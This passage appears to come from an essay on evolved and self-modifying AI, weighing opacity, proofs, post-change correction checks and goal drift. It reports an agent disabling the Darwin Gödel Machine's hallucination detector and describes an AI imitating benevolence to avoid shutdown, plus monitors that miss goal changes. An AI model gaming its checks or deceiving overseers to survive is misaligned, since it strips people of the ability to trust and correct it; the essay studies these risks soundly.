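Grace and colleagues list two objections to their own argument. The first is that people already develop some technologies without understanding the mechanisms, such as drugs found by trial and error. But a drug's formula stays the same after doctors start prescribing it, so its trial results remain relevant, whereas a system that modifies itself can make its earlier test results out of date. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the argument gives some reason to think opaque technology is riskier than other technology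 but no estimate of how large the risk is.

### A second layer of opacity

There are still reasons to worry about evolution in particular. One is that when several candidates have the same score, the search wanders among them and tends to end up with the most numerous kinds, as Langdon and Poli's theory of bloat suggests. If there are many more ways to pass the tests with hidden extra behaviour than without it, this wandering favours programs that have some. Plain gradient descent wanders less because it stops changing a network once no small change would reduce the error, but the network it reaches may still have hidden extra behaviour.

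More importantly, if an evolutionary search designs the learning algorithm, people may understand neither the algorithm nor what it learns. With an ordinary neural network, people wrote the learning algorithm, which is short enough to study, and only the trained network is opaque. An evolved algorithm could also change how the system learns from every later correction. HADA's hyper agent, which can rewrite the instructions for making further changes, is an early step in this direction, although its instructions are in plain language.

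In the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky praises statistical learning methods because researchers often understand them well enough to say what kind of regularity a method assumes and exploits. That helps them anticipate when it will fail. For example, a method that fits straight lines will do badly on data that curve.

Even so, a readable learning algorithm leaves most of the safety problem unsolved. What an AI learns from a book may be opaque however clearly people wrote its learning rule. An AI that learns concepts its makers do not have must contain something they did not put in by hand. Evolving the learning algorithm adds a second layer of opacity and makes this hard problem worse, but avoiding evolutionary search does not make what the AI has learned readable.

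### Can proof stop the drift?

One response to compounding errors is to accept only changes that come with a proof. Yudkowsky points out that, despite Rice's theorem, engineers build chips that multiply reliably, because they use designs they can understand. He and his colleagues hope for something similar in AI. A chip runs code almost perfectly predictably, so it may be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do and how it will rewrite itself, even though nobody can guarantee that its plans will succeed in the world. They cite Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a theoretical toy system of this kind.

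The creators of the Darwin Gödel Machine gave up that requirement as impractical. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post about the research programme of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), also argues that developers who do not insist on a proof will probably finish first. It adds that even a design that is safe on paper will contain errors once people build it, so the finished system will need the same safeguards as an unproved one.

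CryptOpt weakens the case against evolution because its code comes from a random search but still has a proof of correctness. Evolution and proof are therefore compatible, and "intrinsically unsuited" is too strong a description of a search that only proposes changes. A self-improving AI could in principle evolve a faster sorting routine and install it only after it is proved correct.

This works for parts of an AI that have an exact specification, but a goal such as benefiting people has none. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves say that human values are extremely complicated and not visible at a glance. Proofs that take less work would make it easier to show that a change preserves a written goal, but they would not show that the goal is the right one.

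### Correction between changes

People can also protect the goal without a proof, by looking for errors after each change and undoing the bad ones. Suppose 1% of changes damage the goal, but an independent check catches 90% of those and restores the previous version. Only 0.1% of changes then do lasting damage, and the chance that the goal survives 100 changes rises from 37% to 90%. But this depends on the check catching errors that the selection score missed. If both miss the same kinds of errors, the check may catch almost none of the damaging changes, and the chance stays near 37%.

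AIDE² shows that hidden scores can reject some rewrites that look good on public scores. The agent that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination detector shows that a check can fail when the system being tested can alter the evidence the check relies on. Neither experiment measured how well people could detect a change in an AI's goals.

Researchers also disagree about what evolution would favour. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure would come to value their own reproduction and spend resources on it instead of on supporting people. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, finds arguments of this sort unconvincing. It compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people with foresight choose which individuals breed. They can select for docility and obedience, so the results may be very different from those of natural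 selection.

The comparison is a good objection to the idea that any evolved AI must be selfish, but it is weaker against the original argument because a breeder can select only for traits she can observe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since its developers would otherwise shut it down. Selecting for obedient behaviour would then keep both obedient AIs and good imitators. This scenario requires an AI that can understand its situation and plan ahead, which Feldt's controllers and Layzell's radio could not do. Correction is therefore most reliable while a system is weak, and past success in correcting it may not continue as it grows more capable.

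### Which questions partial analysis can answer

People may not need to understand every part of an AI to know that its goal has stayed the same. Thompson and Layzell ruled out one kind of long-term failure in their circuit without discovering how it measured time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, and if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that verification of a general AI has to establish what the system is trying to do, because nobody can check its behaviour in every situation it may meet.

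This task is narrower than explaining the whole system, but it may not be easier. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its definition of winning into the code and knew where to find it, but an evolved program or trained network may have no separate part that defines its goal. MIRI's essay describes methods for extracting readable rules from a neural network so that engineers can analyse them formally. These methods were still primitive in 2013, and a proof about the extracted rules applies to the network only where the rules describe it accurately.

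Some narrower questions are much easier to answer. For example, engineers who don't understand how an agent works can still verify that it has no access to the code that calculates its score. This check rules out one route to failure, but it doesn't show whether the agent's goals have changed, which is the central question.

### Misplaced trust and drifting aims

Yudkowsky's argument is about a capable system whose aims drift. In most of the documented failures of evolved programs, the danger is instead that people trust a poor solution with a critical job. The biased mortgage program and the brake controllers that exploited Feldt's overflow had no aims, but the controllers would still have been dangerous on a real runway.

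Misplaced trust in a single bad program can cause harm, even if the program is not intelligent and does not modify itself. The harm depends on what people connect it to. Drifting aims cause harm only in a system that pursues goals, changes over time and is capable enough to do damage that people cannot easily stop. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar distinction between harm to individuals, such as an unjustly refused mortgage, and harm on a global scale, such as human extinction.

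The two dangers call for different precautions. A mechanical limit on brake pressure protects the pilot because the controller cannot change the limit. Checking the controller thoroughly before installation also helps, because the program does not change afterwards. For a self-improving system, the same check covers only the version tested, and a more capable version may get around a limit that its predecessor could not. Keeping a program weak reduces the danger from drifting aims but does not make its answers correct.

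The evidence is stronger for the danger of trusting an evolved solution's score than for the danger of a self-improving AI's goals drifting. Many evolved patches, kernels and controllers would have caused trouble if people had relied on their scores. Experiments with self-modifying agents support one part of the argument about drift, because they show that edits can raise a score while defeating its purpose. They do not show an AI losing a benevolent goal over many changes and then resisting correction. That claim still rests on reasoning about more capable systems.

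One danger can lead to the other. Suppose engineers evolve a small program to monitor a powerful AI for signs that its goals have changed. The monitor passes its tests but misses a kind of change that the tests did not include. The monitor is too simple to have goals of its own, but if the engineers trust it, the AI's goals could drift without anyone noticing.
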